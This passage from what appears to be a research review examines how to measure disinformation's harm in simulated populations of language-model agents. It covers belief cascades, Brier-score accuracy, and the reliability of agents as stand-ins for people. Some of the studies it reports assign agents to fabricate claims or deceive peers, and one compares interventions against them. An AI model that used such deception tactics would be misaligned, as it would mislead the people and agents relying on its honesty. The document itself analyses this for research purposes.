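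The pattern of links also affected the final proportion of believers. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, with nearly random ones that had the same average number of links. Over 100 runs of each, the final proportion averaged 0.67 in the clustered networks and 0.43 in the random ones. New believers in a clustered network often have neighbours in common, so an undecided agent is more likely to hear from several of them. A random network spreads the same number of believers over more of the population, where each may be too isolated to convince anyone, so wider reach can produce fewer believers.

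Tree measures such as depth and structural virality do not always apply to the spread of belief. An agent that adopts a claim because three neighbours accept it has no single parent in the tree, so these measures are undefined, although the number of believers can still be counted.

### Hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis if its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested for this by raising the proportion of agents who never abandon the belief, called zealots, from 0 to 40% and then lowering it to 0 again. In this experiment, the other agents could both adopt the belief and give it up. The test measures the area between the curves for the way up and the way down:

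$$A_{\text{hyst}}=\int_0^{0.4}\left[f_{\text{down}}(z)-f_{\text{up}}(z)\right]dz$$

Here $z$ is the proportion of zealots and $f$ is the resulting proportion of believers. The area is zero if the belief recedes exactly as it spread. If instead only the zealots believe until their proportion reaches $z^*$, and everyone then adopts the belief and keeps it, the area is $z^*-z^{*2}/2$, or 0.18 when $z^*$ is 20%.

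For the Qwen agents, the loop's area was 0.067 for a plausible temperature forecast, 0.096 for a borderline one and 0.252 for an implausible one. If we simplify by assuming a sudden takeover, these areas correspond to about 7%, 10% and 30% zealots. Once the population reached consensus, every agent kept believing the forecast even after the zealots were gone. Forecasts of commuting times produced similar loops. With a Mistral model, the loop for the implausible temperature was almost as large, but the loop for the plausible one disappeared because agents adopted that claim so readily.

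This is a stronger test of persistence than waiting a few rounds after a campaign ends, because it shows how much pressure created the belief and whether removing that pressure reverses it. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a false belief is far harder to establish than to maintain. But the agents could not check the claims, which were forecasts, and they received no contrary evidence as the zealots disappeared. An agent in a unanimous population was told only that all its peers still believed the claim. The experiment therefore shows that consensus can survive without a campaign, but it did not test whether consensus can survive a correction.

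### Cascade size as a criterion

If cascade size is the harm measure in the general schema, a campaign is disinformation if it makes cascades larger. One difficulty is that people share things they do not believe. Choi and colleagues cite a finding by Pennycook and Rand that people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. Some may do so to amuse or warn their friends. If replies count, a post that attracts twenty refutations and no support has a cascade of 21 messages. Agents can also change a message as they pass it on, so later messages in the tree may not make the original claim.

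Accurate messages and corrections also produce cascades, so a large cascade does not necessarily mean that disinformation spread. For example, Nasim and Fay's campaign agent debunked the vaccine-autism claim it was instructed to promote, so wider sharing of its messages would have spread the correction. Ignition probability has the same limitation because it counts any claim that most agents come to accept, whether true or false.

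Counting only cascades of false messages is a reasonable way to monitor a real platform, where beliefs are hard to observe and a widely shared falsehood could mislead many people. As a definition of disinformation, though, it classifies messages by their content first and uses the population only to measure how far they spread. It would also miss the propagandist in the selective-sharing model, who sends only true results.

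A campaign may have little need for cascades. The policy makers never pass on that propagandist's messages, so each message has a cascade depth of 0, whether the policy makers end up slightly misled or nearly certain of a falsehood.

If a campaign affects only the agents it reaches, its effect on average stance is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{change in mean stance}=\frac{\text{reach}}{N}\times\text{average change among those reached}$$

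In a population of 1,000, a campaign that reaches 500 agents and moves each by 0.01 changes the mean by 0.005, the same as a campaign that reaches five agents and moves each by 1. Equal reach can also have unequal effects. In IO Factory, for example, exposures changed trust in public institutions much more often than trust in Russia.

Even the change in mean stance can miss a campaign's effect on collective decisions. Suppose the five agents are a majority of a nine-member board that decides whether to approve a vaccine. The second campaign's effect averaged over the board alone is 0.56, and it may determine the vote. The first campaign reached a hundred times as many agents but may not have changed the board's decision.

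## Loss of accuracy

Accuracy measures compare agents' beliefs with the truth, whereas variance, cascade size and reach can be the same whether a claim is true or false. A population loses accuracy when its credences end up further from the truth than they were at the start, or than they would have been without a campaign.

### Three ways to score a population

Researchers can score a population's accuracy in at least three ways:

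- the share of agents on the right side, which for a false claim means those with a credence below 0.5
- the error of the average credence, which treats the population as though it held a single opinion
- the average error of the agents, which scores each agent separately and then takes the mean

The last two require a definition of error. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence $c_i$ and the truth $\theta$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

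$$B_i=(c_i-\theta)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect, an agent at 0.5 scores 0.25, and an agent who is certain of the wrong answer scores 1.

*On the accuracy of group credences* (Pettigrew, 2016) explains why squaring matters. Pettigrew requires a measure of inaccuracy to be strictly proper, which means that someone with a given credence should expect that credence to score better than any other. Plain distance fails this test. An agent with a credence of 0.3 would expect a credence of $x$ to have an error of $0.3(1-x)+0.7x$, or $0.3+0.4x$, which is smallest when $x$ is 0. The agent could therefore expect to improve its score by becoming certain, without new evidence, that the claim is false. With squared distance, the expected error is smallest when $x$ is 0.3.

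The average Brier score of a population depends on both its mean credence $m$ and the spread around that mean. For a false claim, $\theta$ is 0, so the score is the average of $c_i^2$. Writing each credence as $m+(c_i-m)$ and squaring gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i^2=m^2+\frac{2m}{N}\sum_i(c_i-m)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(c_i-m)^2$$

The differences from the mean add up to zero, so the middle term disappears and leaves

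$$\bar B=m^2+V_c$$

where $V_c$ is the variance of the credences. For a true claim, $(1-m)^2$ replaces $m^2$. The table applies this to the false claim in the ten-agent example.

| Measure | Start | No campaign | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the right side | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Squared error of the mean credence | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Variance of credences | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
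| Average Brier score | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

In outcome B, the average Brier score falls from 0.33 at the start to 0.32 at the end, so a researcher who compared only these two values would report a small gain in accuracy. Without the campaign, the score would have fallen to 0.17, so the campaign caused a loss of 0.15. This loss does not show in the mean credence or the number of agents on the right side, because both are the same as they would have been without the campaign.

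The loss comes from agents growing more confident in the false claim. Suppose the campaign moved five agents from 0.3 to 0 and the other five from 0.5 to 0.8. Every agent moved by 0.3, but the five that moved towards the truth improved their scores by only 0.09 each, while the other five worsened theirs by 0.39 each. If accuracy were measured by plain distance from the truth, the two movements would cancel out and the average would show no harm.

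The formula also implies that agents can improve their average score just by agreeing. *We ought to agree* (2012) concludes that a group whose members disagree can become more accurate by averaging their credences. If all ten agents in the example moved from their starting credences to 0.5, the average Brier score would fall from 0.33 to 0.25, although nobody had learned anything. The agents who started at 0.1 would do worse, which is why the paper suggests that norms for individuals and norms for groups can conflict.

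A campaign can benefit from this effect. If it moved all ten agents to 0.57, average belief in the falsehood would rise by 0.07, but the average Brier score would be 0.325, slightly better than at the start. Reporting the squared mean and the variance separately shows the shift towards error, which the gain from agreement would otherwise hide.

### Facts lost along a chain

Researchers can also measure the accuracy of what agents write. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) sent ten short news articles down chains of 30 agents. Each agent rewrote the version it received and passed it to the next. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and each had one of 21 personas, such as a medical expert, a lifestyle influencer or a young parent.

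For each article, an auditor wrote ten factual questions and, after every rewrite, checked how many of the answers a reader could still recover. The misinformation index is the number of answers that a reader can no longer recover, from 0 to 10. The misinformation propagation rate is its average along the chain:

$$\text{MPR}=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{k=0}^{30}\text{MI}_k$$

Here $\text{MI}_k$ is the index after $k$ rewrites, and the original article scores 0. Maurya and colleagues call a rate of up to 1 a "factual error", a rate above 1 and up to 3 a "lie", and any higher rate "propaganda". They sent all ten articles through each of 42 chains, 21 in which every agent had the same persona and 21 in which the personas were mixed.

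| Personas in the chain | Factual error | Lie | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same throughout | 47 | 97 | 66 |
| Mixed | 13 | 18 | 179 |

Young parents lost the most facts, with an average rate of 5.48. Medical experts, technology experts and politically neutral news agencies were among those that kept the most. In many of the worst chains, the index jumped between about the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high.

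The index measures only whether a rewrite preserves facts from the original article, so labels such as "propaganda" overstate what a score shows. One article reported that violent crime in the United States had fallen by 3%, murder by 11.6% and rape by 9.4%. A rewrite that said only that violent crime had fallen would be true, but it would probably fail most of the ten questions and count as propaganda. A rewrite that kept all the figures and added an invented scandal could score 0, the best possible score, because the auditor asks only about facts in the original. The young parents lost more facts than the persona instructed to create conflict, but some loss was to be expected because their prompt told them to remove or play down anything unsuitable for children.

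The rate also depends heavily on when the facts are lost. A chain that loses four of its ten facts in the first rewrite and keeps the other six has a rate of 4, which classifies it as propaganda. A chain that keeps all ten facts until the 22nd rewrite and then loses them all has a rate of 3, so it is classified as a lie, which is less severe.

The results for mixed chains can be explained by how the chains were built. Each agent sees only the previous version, so a fact that one agent drops is usually gone for good, and a limit on repeated personas forced each mixed chain to draw on many of them, including some that discard facts readily. This is a simpler explanation than that of Maurya and colleagues, who take the results as evidence that diverse audiences rapidly turn small distortions into severe ones. A network in which agents could compare several versions, or return to the original,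 might do much better. The index is most useful for locating where information disappears, and it does not establish what any reader came to believe.

### One fabricator among five honest agents

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents directly whether they accepted a false claim. The researchers wrote 540 claims about things that do not exist, ranging from highly plausible to impossible. One claim was that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022.

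Each population had one fabricator, which argued for the claim, and five honest agents with no assigned position. The fabricator first published an article on a small simulated web, where the existing pages gave only background and never mentioned the invented thing. In each of the next ten rounds, the agents searched this web, read their neighbours' messages and consulted their own notes, then accepted the claim, rejected it or said they were uncertain. The fabricator published another supporting article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

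Without any messages or search results, the ten models Yu and colleagues tested accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, between 33.7% and 96.0% of honest agents accepted a claim, depending on the model and the network. Averaged over three networks, the share was 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. Across four Qwen models, agents accepted the most plausible claims 97.8% of the time and still accepted the impossible ones 82.4% of the time.

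Testing agents one at a time would therefore have given little warning of how the population would behave. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that the factual accuracy of individual agents cannot adequately explain a false consensus among them.

Most of the error seems to have come from each agent reading the fabricator's articles for itself, and little from agents persuading one another. In further tests with Qwen3-8B, agents that could only search the web accepted 85.0% of claims, while those that could only talk to each other accepted 27.5%. Agents with search, conversation and memory accepted 84.4%, and still accepted 83.1% when honest agents never published anything.

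The figures also do not reliably show which models are most gullible, because the fabricator normally ran on the same model as the honest agents. A model's score therefore reflects both how well it argues for a falsehood and how readily it accepts one. Honest Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 47.2% of the full set of claims when the fabricator also ran on Opus, but 10.0% of a sample of 100 claims when it ran on the small Qwen3-8B model. Llama-3.1-8B agents accepted a larger share from the Qwen fabricator (81.2%) than from one running on their own model (64.7%).

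To test persistence, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator at round 5 and let the honest agents continue. By round 10, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility in either of the two models tested. However, the fabricator's articles stayed on the web, which was the agents' main source. The agents still had most of the evidence they relied on, so it is unclear whether their beliefs would have lasted without it.

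Yu and colleagues then compared four ways of limiting the damage, again with the fabricator leaving at round 5. The reminder and the labels were in place from the start, and the two corrections started in round 6.

| Intervention | Honest agents accepting | Claims accepted by all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Labels marking background pages as official | 83.4% | 80.0% |
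| Refutation article added to the web | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

Correcting the specific claim worked far better than general caution, but the acceptance rate does not show whether the agents that did not accept the claim rejected it or were uncertain. If acceptance counts as a credence of 1, uncertainty as 0.5 and rejection as 0, the average Brier score after the correction was between 0.28 and 0.46. The score for Qwen3-8B agents that had never encountered the fabricator was between 0.04 and 0.28. The corrected population may therefore have been about as accurate as one that nobody had deceived, or much less accurate.

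All 540 claims were false, so an agent that refused to believe anything new would have scored perfectly. Some of the acceptance may also have been reasonable. In the wristband example, one honest GPT-5.5 agent was uncertain because only a single article mentioned the product. In the next round, its search returned three articles that did, all written by agents in the simulation, and it accepted the claim. The agent mistook repetition for independent confirmation, but products like this appear often, so believing the claim was more reasonable than believing an impossible one. Adding true but unfamiliar claims would help to distinguish gullibility from a sensible willingness to learn.

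### Exposure, discussion and doubt

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both true and false information. Agents running on three open-weight models answered factual, commonsense and moral questions, sometimes after reading a passage. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly, by 0.12 to 0.43, while a relevant true passage raised it. Irrelevant or empty passages usually changed it by at most 0.06.

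A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 0.18 of the accuracy of groups that decided by vote. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true, so it did not simply make agents ignore everything.

Becker and colleagues also separated the effect of reading a falsehood from the effect of discussing it. They compared debates among three agents with a baseline that took the majority vote of three independent answers from the same model. In each comparison, the same number in both groups had read the false passage. When one of the three was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the baseline, and on moral questions it was worse by 0.07 to 0.12 when the debating agents also decided by vote. When two or three were misinformed, debate recovered up to 0.24 in some cases. Comparison with a matched no-campaign run gives the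 total loss, but the majority-vote baseline is needed to measure how much of that loss discussion caused or prevented.

A majority vote can also hide how many individuals are wrong. Suppose informed agents are right 90% of the time, misinformed agents are right 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. Misinforming one of three informed agents lowers their average accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70, but lowers the accuracy of their majority vote only from 0.97 to 0.86.

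In the object-tracking experiment in *When Truth Is Distributed*, five agents had to work out where an object had ended up, although each had seen only some of its moves. The experiment used 120 stories and three models, for 360 runs with honest agents and 360 with one deceiver. At least three of the four agents other than the one assigned to deceive gave the correct location in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the deceptive ones. The share of individual votes for the correct location was 50.6 percentage points lower in the deceptive runs.

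The deceiver could prevent the group from finding the truth without convincing anyone of a falsehood. Agents could answer that they did not know, and about half of the failed runs with a deceiver ended either with no consensus or with a majority giving that answer. A measure that counted only false beliefs would have missed these failures.

In another test, three observers who had seen none of the moves joined the discussion. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true location also fell. Whether the observers helped depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, quantifies this for yes-or-no claims. Two agents who each assign a probability of 0.5 average 0.25, while two who are certain, one right and one wrong, average 0.5.

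### Accuracy loss as the harm measure

Accuracy loss seems closer to what people mean by the harm of disinformation than polarization, convergence or reach does. Fallis describes the harm as false belief and Simion describes it as ignorance, and the Brier score can detect both. It also works in cases where the other measures fail. In the earlier example of a correction spreading through a misinformed population, variance peaks when half the agents have learned the truth, but by then the average Brier score has improved from 0.90 to 0.45 (a lower score is more accurate). The score also correctly worsens when the propagandist sends only true but selected results.

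Pettigrew's view supports this choice. He holds that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value for credences as representations of the world. If he is right, a campaign that leaves accuracy intact may still do political or emotional harm, but it does not harm people's beliefs as such. However, accuracy loss does not show who is to blame, and in some cases it yields no result or an unreliable one.

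Loss of accuracy is hard to measure on value questions. Becker and colleagues scored moral judgements against the fixed answers in an existing dataset. This works as a test of whether a passage changed an agent's answer, but calling the change a loss of accuracy assumes that the dataset is right about morality. In a dispute over values, researchers can still score related factual beliefs, such as how often a medical procedure has complications.

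On contested factual claims, there is a truth but the researcher does not know it. One option is to score agents against the credence $p$ of well-informed experts. The expected Brier score of an agent with credence $c$ is then

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term is the same for everyone, so agents score worse the further their credence is from the experts'. If experts gave the claim in the ten-agent example a credence of 0.3, outcomes A and B would be equally bad, each 0.17 above the minimum. If the claim were known to be false, A would be much worse. The ranking of campaigns can therefore depend on whom the researcher counts as an expert, which may be what the two sides disagree about.

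Accuracy scores also penalize justified doubt. Pettigrew imagines two historians who each find one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Neither knows about the other's discovery, so both reasonably give the theory a low credence, and both score badly. Comparison with a no-campaign run keeps this kind of error from being attributed to the campaign, since the agents would have made it anyway.

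Scoring a campaign on a single claim can penalize good advice to be cautious. Suppose a science editor persuades readers to lower their credence in new findings from 0.8 to 0.6 until other laboratories have repeated them. For a finding that turns out to be true, the readers' Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.16, and the editor appears to have misinformed them. But if half of such findings turn out to be false, the average score over all of them improves from 0.34 to 0.26. Scoring the campaign over many claims of the same kind therefore gives the editor proper credit.

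Measuring belief in several claims also helps with the opposite case, in which someone forges a study to support a true claim. The forgery makes agents' beliefs more accurate about the claim but less accurate about whether the study took place. A simulation that measures only belief in the main claim would record the forgery as a benefit.

The hardest case is a campaign that damages trust without changing any belief the researcher measures. In the earlier example, the population starts with a credence of 0.5 in the true claim that a vaccine is safe. If a campaign persuades everyone who trusts the health agency to suspect it of issuing false reassurances, their credence stays at 0.5, so the accuracy loss on this claim is zero. When the agency then truthfully reports that it has found no sign of harm, their credence falls to 0.33, with a Brier score of 0.44. If they had still trusted the agency,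 their credence would have risen to 0.82, with a score of 0.03.

The campaign's damage appears only when the population receives accurate information. To look for it, a researcher could send the same accurate message to the campaign population and its matched no-campaign population after the campaign ends, then compare how much each learns.

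## How far the measurements can be trusted

Every measure of belief is calculated from numbers that a researcher assigns to agents, so an average or a Brier score can be no more reliable than those numbers. Even accurate measurements may apply only to one simulator running one language model, and an effect that appears in every simulator may still not occur in people.

### Instruments for reading belief

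| Instrument | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent's answer to a question about its stance | The wording of the question can change the answer |
| Outside stance probe | The stance that another model or a rule finds in the agent's text | The agent may write one thing and answer another in private |
| Judge model | A rating of each message, which the program converts into a change of belief | The rating helps to produce the belief, so it cannot also confirm it |
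| Behaviour | What the agent shares, whom it follows or how it votes | The agent may act for other reasons |

Self-reports can depend on details unrelated to belief. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) asked a population of agents whether they would rather vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Support for Trump was 48% when his name came first and 15% when Harris's did. Averaging the two gives 32%, but agents whose answers change that much may have no settled preference to measure.

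Surveying agents can also change what they do next. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues surveyed their agents eleven times per run, and in about half of the runs the program added the question and the agent's answer to the agent's prompt. Many agents then wrote about little except the survey topic.

In populations running on a Qwen model, consensus (the share of agents who gave the more popular answer) fell by 0.107 over a run when agents could not see their earlier survey answers, but by only 0.004 when they could. A researcher who left the answers in the prompt would have concluded that opinion was stable. With another model, Minitaur, consensus fell by 0.095 either way. Keeping survey answers out of later prompts avoids the problem, as does running a probe on the log after the run, as Nasim and Fay did.

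A probe that reads public posts can still miss what agents would say in private. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded public messages and private opinions from 2,788 people in the United States, who discussed 107 controversial statements in groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6, exchanged posts and chat messages with each of the other three in turn, and then rated it again. The researchers also built an agent to imitate each participant, giving it that person's demographic details, opening opinion and first post. The table shows the change in the standard deviation of stances within a group.

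| Group members | Change in public posts | Change in private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | -0.08 | -0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 agents | -0.18 | -0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 agents after training on human discussions | -0.11 | -0.06 |

The untrained agents converged almost twice as much in their private ratings as in their public posts. The trained agents converged slightly more than people in their posts and slightly less in their ratings, so whether they appear to converge more or less than people depends on the measure. Part of the gap between the measures may come from timing, because the post figures cover the change from the first post to the third, while the rating figures cover the whole discussion.

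*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes a design that measures the same conversation in several ways. Agents state how far they agree with a reply, and an outside grader judges the level of agreement from the text without seeing that statement. The design also tracks changes of position at each turn and over the whole debate, along with the probabilities the model assigns to answers. Separate measures matter because some agents are told to be friendly and others hostile, and a friendly reply can look like agreement when the agent's position has not changed.

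### Recovering a known parameter

Two instruments can agree and both be wrong. A stricter test needs agents whose beliefs the researcher has set in advance, such as the agents with stored credences that Akbar and colleagues built. Each of these agents also has a number $\kappa$ for its stubbornness. An agent with a $\kappa$ of 4 treats its starting opinion as though it rested on four earlier messages. When it hears its first message, its credence moves from $b$ to

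$$b'=b+\frac{e-b}{\kappa+1}$$

where $e$ is the credence that a second model, the appraiser, reads from the speaker's words. Rearranging gives the stubbornness:

$$\kappa=\frac{e-b}{b'-b}-1$$

Putting $e$ into this formula would always return the right answer, because the program used $e$ to update the agent. Akbar and colleagues instead put in the speaker's stored credence $s$, so the estimate is correct only if the text conveyed the speaker's belief and the appraiser read it accurately. Later messages need a longer formula, because agents gradually forget what they have heard and drift back towards their starting opinion.

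Suppose a listener with a $\kappa$ of 4 starts at a credence of 0.5 and hears a speaker whose credence is 0.8. If the appraiser reads the speaker's text as 0.8, the listener moves to 0.56 and the estimate of $\kappa$ is $0.3/0.06-1=4$. If the text overstates the speaker's credence and the appraiser reads it as 0.87, the listener moves to 0.574. The estimate then falls to about 3.1, so the listener looks easier to persuade than it is.

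Akbar and colleagues tried seven values of $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 32. The table gives some of the estimates, the relative error over the whole test, and the result of the earlier experiment in which very pliable agents should have reached a consensus near 0.50.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate when $\kappa$ is 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
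| Estimate when $\kappa$ is 4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Estimate when $\kappa$ is 32 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| Relative error | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Consensus (0.50 expected) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

An instrument can pass a recovery test for one quantity and fail badly on another. Every model ranked the seven levels of stubbornness correctly, though nearly all the estimates were too low. But the two models with the smallest errors in stubbornness had by far the largest errors in consensus. The GPT models made moderate opinions sound more extreme on both sides, which distorts the estimate of $\kappa$ but largely cancels out in the average of a balanced population. Claude exaggerated only rejection, so a credence of 0.35 came out as 0.24, and Llama made every opinion sound more negative than it was.

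The same distortions had much less effect when some agents were stubborn. In those populations, final beliefs matched the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction closely ($R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.99), because the pull towards each agent's starting opinion kept small errors from accumulating.

Akbar and colleagues also asked each agent for its stance on a scale from 0 to 100, and the answers correlated with the stored credences at 0.98 or higher. This offers limited reassurance, because the model has access to the stored credence only if the program describes it in the prompt. The program also gives these agents their stubbornness parameter. Recovering that parameter tests how well text conveys belief, but does not establish that an agent that revises its own opinion has any such fixed trait.

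Subtracting a matched no-campaign run removes some measurement errors but not others. If a probe scores every stance 0.1 too low, the error cancels out. The error does not cancel out if the probe exaggerates rejection by half but scores acceptance correctly. In the ten-agent example, this probe would score the agents at -0.4 as -0.6, but those at -1 would stay at -1 because the scale ends there. The mean without a campaign would then appear to be -0.3 instead of -0.2, while the mean in outcome B would still appear to be -0.2. The second campaign would seem to have raised acceptance by 0.1, although it left the average unchanged.

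### Results that depend on the design

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues ran their survey experiment as part of a larger study of how design choices affect results. They ran 595 simulations, randomly varying the language model, the number of agents (from 64 to 4,096), the network and four other settings. Most of the agents ran on models that the researchers had trained further on social media data.

The language model accounted for 9% of the variation in how consensus changed during a run, more than any other setting, so no single setting explained most of the variation. Some of the rest presumably came from chance, and some from settings whose effects depended on each other.

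Agents in larger populations changed their answers less often between surveys, but this was probably an effect of the measurement schedule. The program selected ten agents at each step and surveyed everyone every 250 steps, so agents took 2,500 turns in total between surveys. This averages about 39 turns per agent in a population of 64, but less than one in a population of 4,096. Many agents in the large populations had read nothing new since the previous survey, so they could hardly have changed their minds.

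Other effects seem to depend on population size. Among agents who changed their answer, letting them see their own survey answers raised the share who moved to the majority view by 7.5 percentage points in populations of 1,024. The difference was small and not statistically significant in populations of 64 and 256, so a pilot study with 64 agents would have missed the effect.

Without the extra training, Qwen agents with short demographic personas almost all agreed on all three survey questions at the start. About 6% changed their answer between surveys, compared with 21% of the trained agents, because there was little disagreement for a conversation to resolve. A study that used only the untrained agents might have attributed their stable answers to resistance to influence rather than to their initial agreement.

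In about half of their runs, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues placed a biased news account at the best-connected point in the network, where it posted stories that favoured one answer to the survey question. They conclude that the account had no measurable effect on any metric, and give p-values for three: the change in consensus (0.62), the rate at which agents changed their answers (0.23) and how easily a classifier could tell the posts from human ones (0.34). They suggest that a single account may be too weak a signal or that the network may have limited its spread.

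With roughly 300 runs on each side, an average effect on consensus much larger than 0.03 is unlikely. But none of these metrics measures whether agents moved towards the answer that the account promoted. If the account persuades 5% of a population to switch to its answer, and 60% already favoured that answer, consensus rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If only 40% favoured it, the other side's majority shrinks and consensus falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Averaged over both cases, a successful campaign has no effect on consensus. The corrected shift in support for the promoted answer would have been a better test.

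### Why runs are the sample

Each of the 595 simulations counts as one observation in that study, however many agents it contained. The earlier formula for agents with correlated errors shows how much this matters. If $\rho$ is now the correlation between final stances within a run, $R$ runs of $N$ agents contain about as much information as

$$\frac{RN}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. For ten runs of 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this is 99. Increasing each population to 10,000 agents raises it only to 100, while doubling the number of runs doubles it to 198. Someone who treated the original 10,000 agents as independent would calculate a standard error about a tenth of its proper size.

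Large message counts can mislead in the same way. Akbar and colleagues estimate stubbornness from 266,000 events per model in which one agent heard another, but those events come from 35 runs. Their result is more reliable than 35 runs might suggest, because the estimates were in the correct order for each random seed.

Generalizing about language-model populations requires sampling several models as well as repeating runs, because more runs of one model don't show how others would behave. The differences between Qwen and Minitaur show how much results can depend on the model.

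### Comparison with people

Researchers who want agents to represent people usually give them personas. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* tested this approach with agents modeled on 341 participants in an earlier experiment on immigration and energy. Each agent received its participant's demographic details and personality scores and rated the same statements from 0 to 4. For the best of twelve models, the correlation between the agents' and participants' ratings was only 0.31.

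The distributions differed too. The models were between 0.28 and 1.40 away from the human sample by the Wasserstein-1 distance. Two random halves of the human sample were 0.064 apart, which indicates how much difference to expect from chance.

The agents then saw the ratings and reasons that their participant had seen. People tended to move towards the average of their peers, with a correlation of about 0.32 between their initial distance from that average and how far they moved. The correlation was higher for eleven of the twelve models, significantly so for eight. The remaining model, a small version of Qwen 3, barely conformed. Agents chose to follow many of the same kinds of peers as people did, but with most models they chose peers whose opinions were further from their own than people did. A simulation that lets agents choose their contacts may therefore understate how readily people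 sort themselves into like-minded groups.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their stance on three topics (universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs) before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. An agent for each person received a persona, the person's actual opening stance and the same comments, and predicted the person's final stance on a five-point scale. In the table, bias is the average human stance minus the average simulated stance, and individual error is the average size of the difference between a person's predicted and actual final stance.

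| Model | Bias | Individual error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | -0.06 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | -0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Only Llama's bias was statistically significant after correction for testing six models. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest bias despite having the second-largest individual error, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Some biases also cancelled out across topics, so the average over all three topics can be accurate even if the result for each topic is not.

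The population-level results were only partly accurate, so they may not make up for the poor predictions of individuals. All six models produced a distribution of final stances that differed significantly from the human one, usually with too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. People often kept their stance and sometimes changed it a lot, while agents changed theirs more often but by less. The simulated averages are therefore more trustworthy than the simulated variances. The agents' rankings of which comments were most convincing were also unrelated to people's, which casts doubt on studies that use agents to compare kinds of message.

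Pohl and colleagues then withheld the real opening stances and had the models predict them from personas. All six models failed, and their predictions of final stances also became significantly biased. Removing demographic and personality details from the original prompts made no consistent difference. The simulations needed people's actual opinions, which most multi-round studies do not supply. Nasim and Fay, for example, assigned stances to personas that contained no opinions.

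Starting agents with real people's opinions may not be enough to keep a long simulation realistic. After one round, the agents' stances are partly generated by the model, and the next round builds on them. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift". They tested only one step, but the discussions in DEBATE somewhat support the concern. Agents there matched people less well when they continued from their own earlier messages than when they received the human ones.

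In one of those discussions, a participant who distrusted mainstream news still called it biased in the last round. The untrained Llama agent imitating this person said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Chuang and colleagues found that such agents respond too strongly to the people they talk to, which helps explain why their groups converge too much.

A small error in each round can compound over a long run. If each round moved every stance 3% closer to neutral, a one-step test would probably not detect it, but after 50 rounds stances would keep only 22% of their original distance from neutral. Subtracting the results of a matched run without the campaign removes much of this drift from the average. It does not remove the effect of excessive conformity, because agents who follow their neighbours too readily also pass on the campaign's influence too readily.

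### Attempts to ground simulations in human data

Training the agents on human discussions is one remedy. In DEBATE, this training improved individual predictions and reduced excess convergence for three families of models, including on topics it had not covered. However, the agents still updated their beliefs differently from people.

Burmester (2026), in *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, a master's thesis, instead takes belief updating away from the agents. The data come from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change their mind. Burmester trained a judge model on 46,846 of these discussions to predict which replies would succeed. In the simulation, an agent with stance $x_i$ that reads a message from an author with stance $x_j$ changes by

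$$\Delta x_i=g\,w\,(x_j-x_i)$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the judge's estimate of the message's persuasive weight. The constant $g$ is 1.04. Burmester chose it so that the average predicted change matched the average change in 1,499 discussions where someone had credited a reply.

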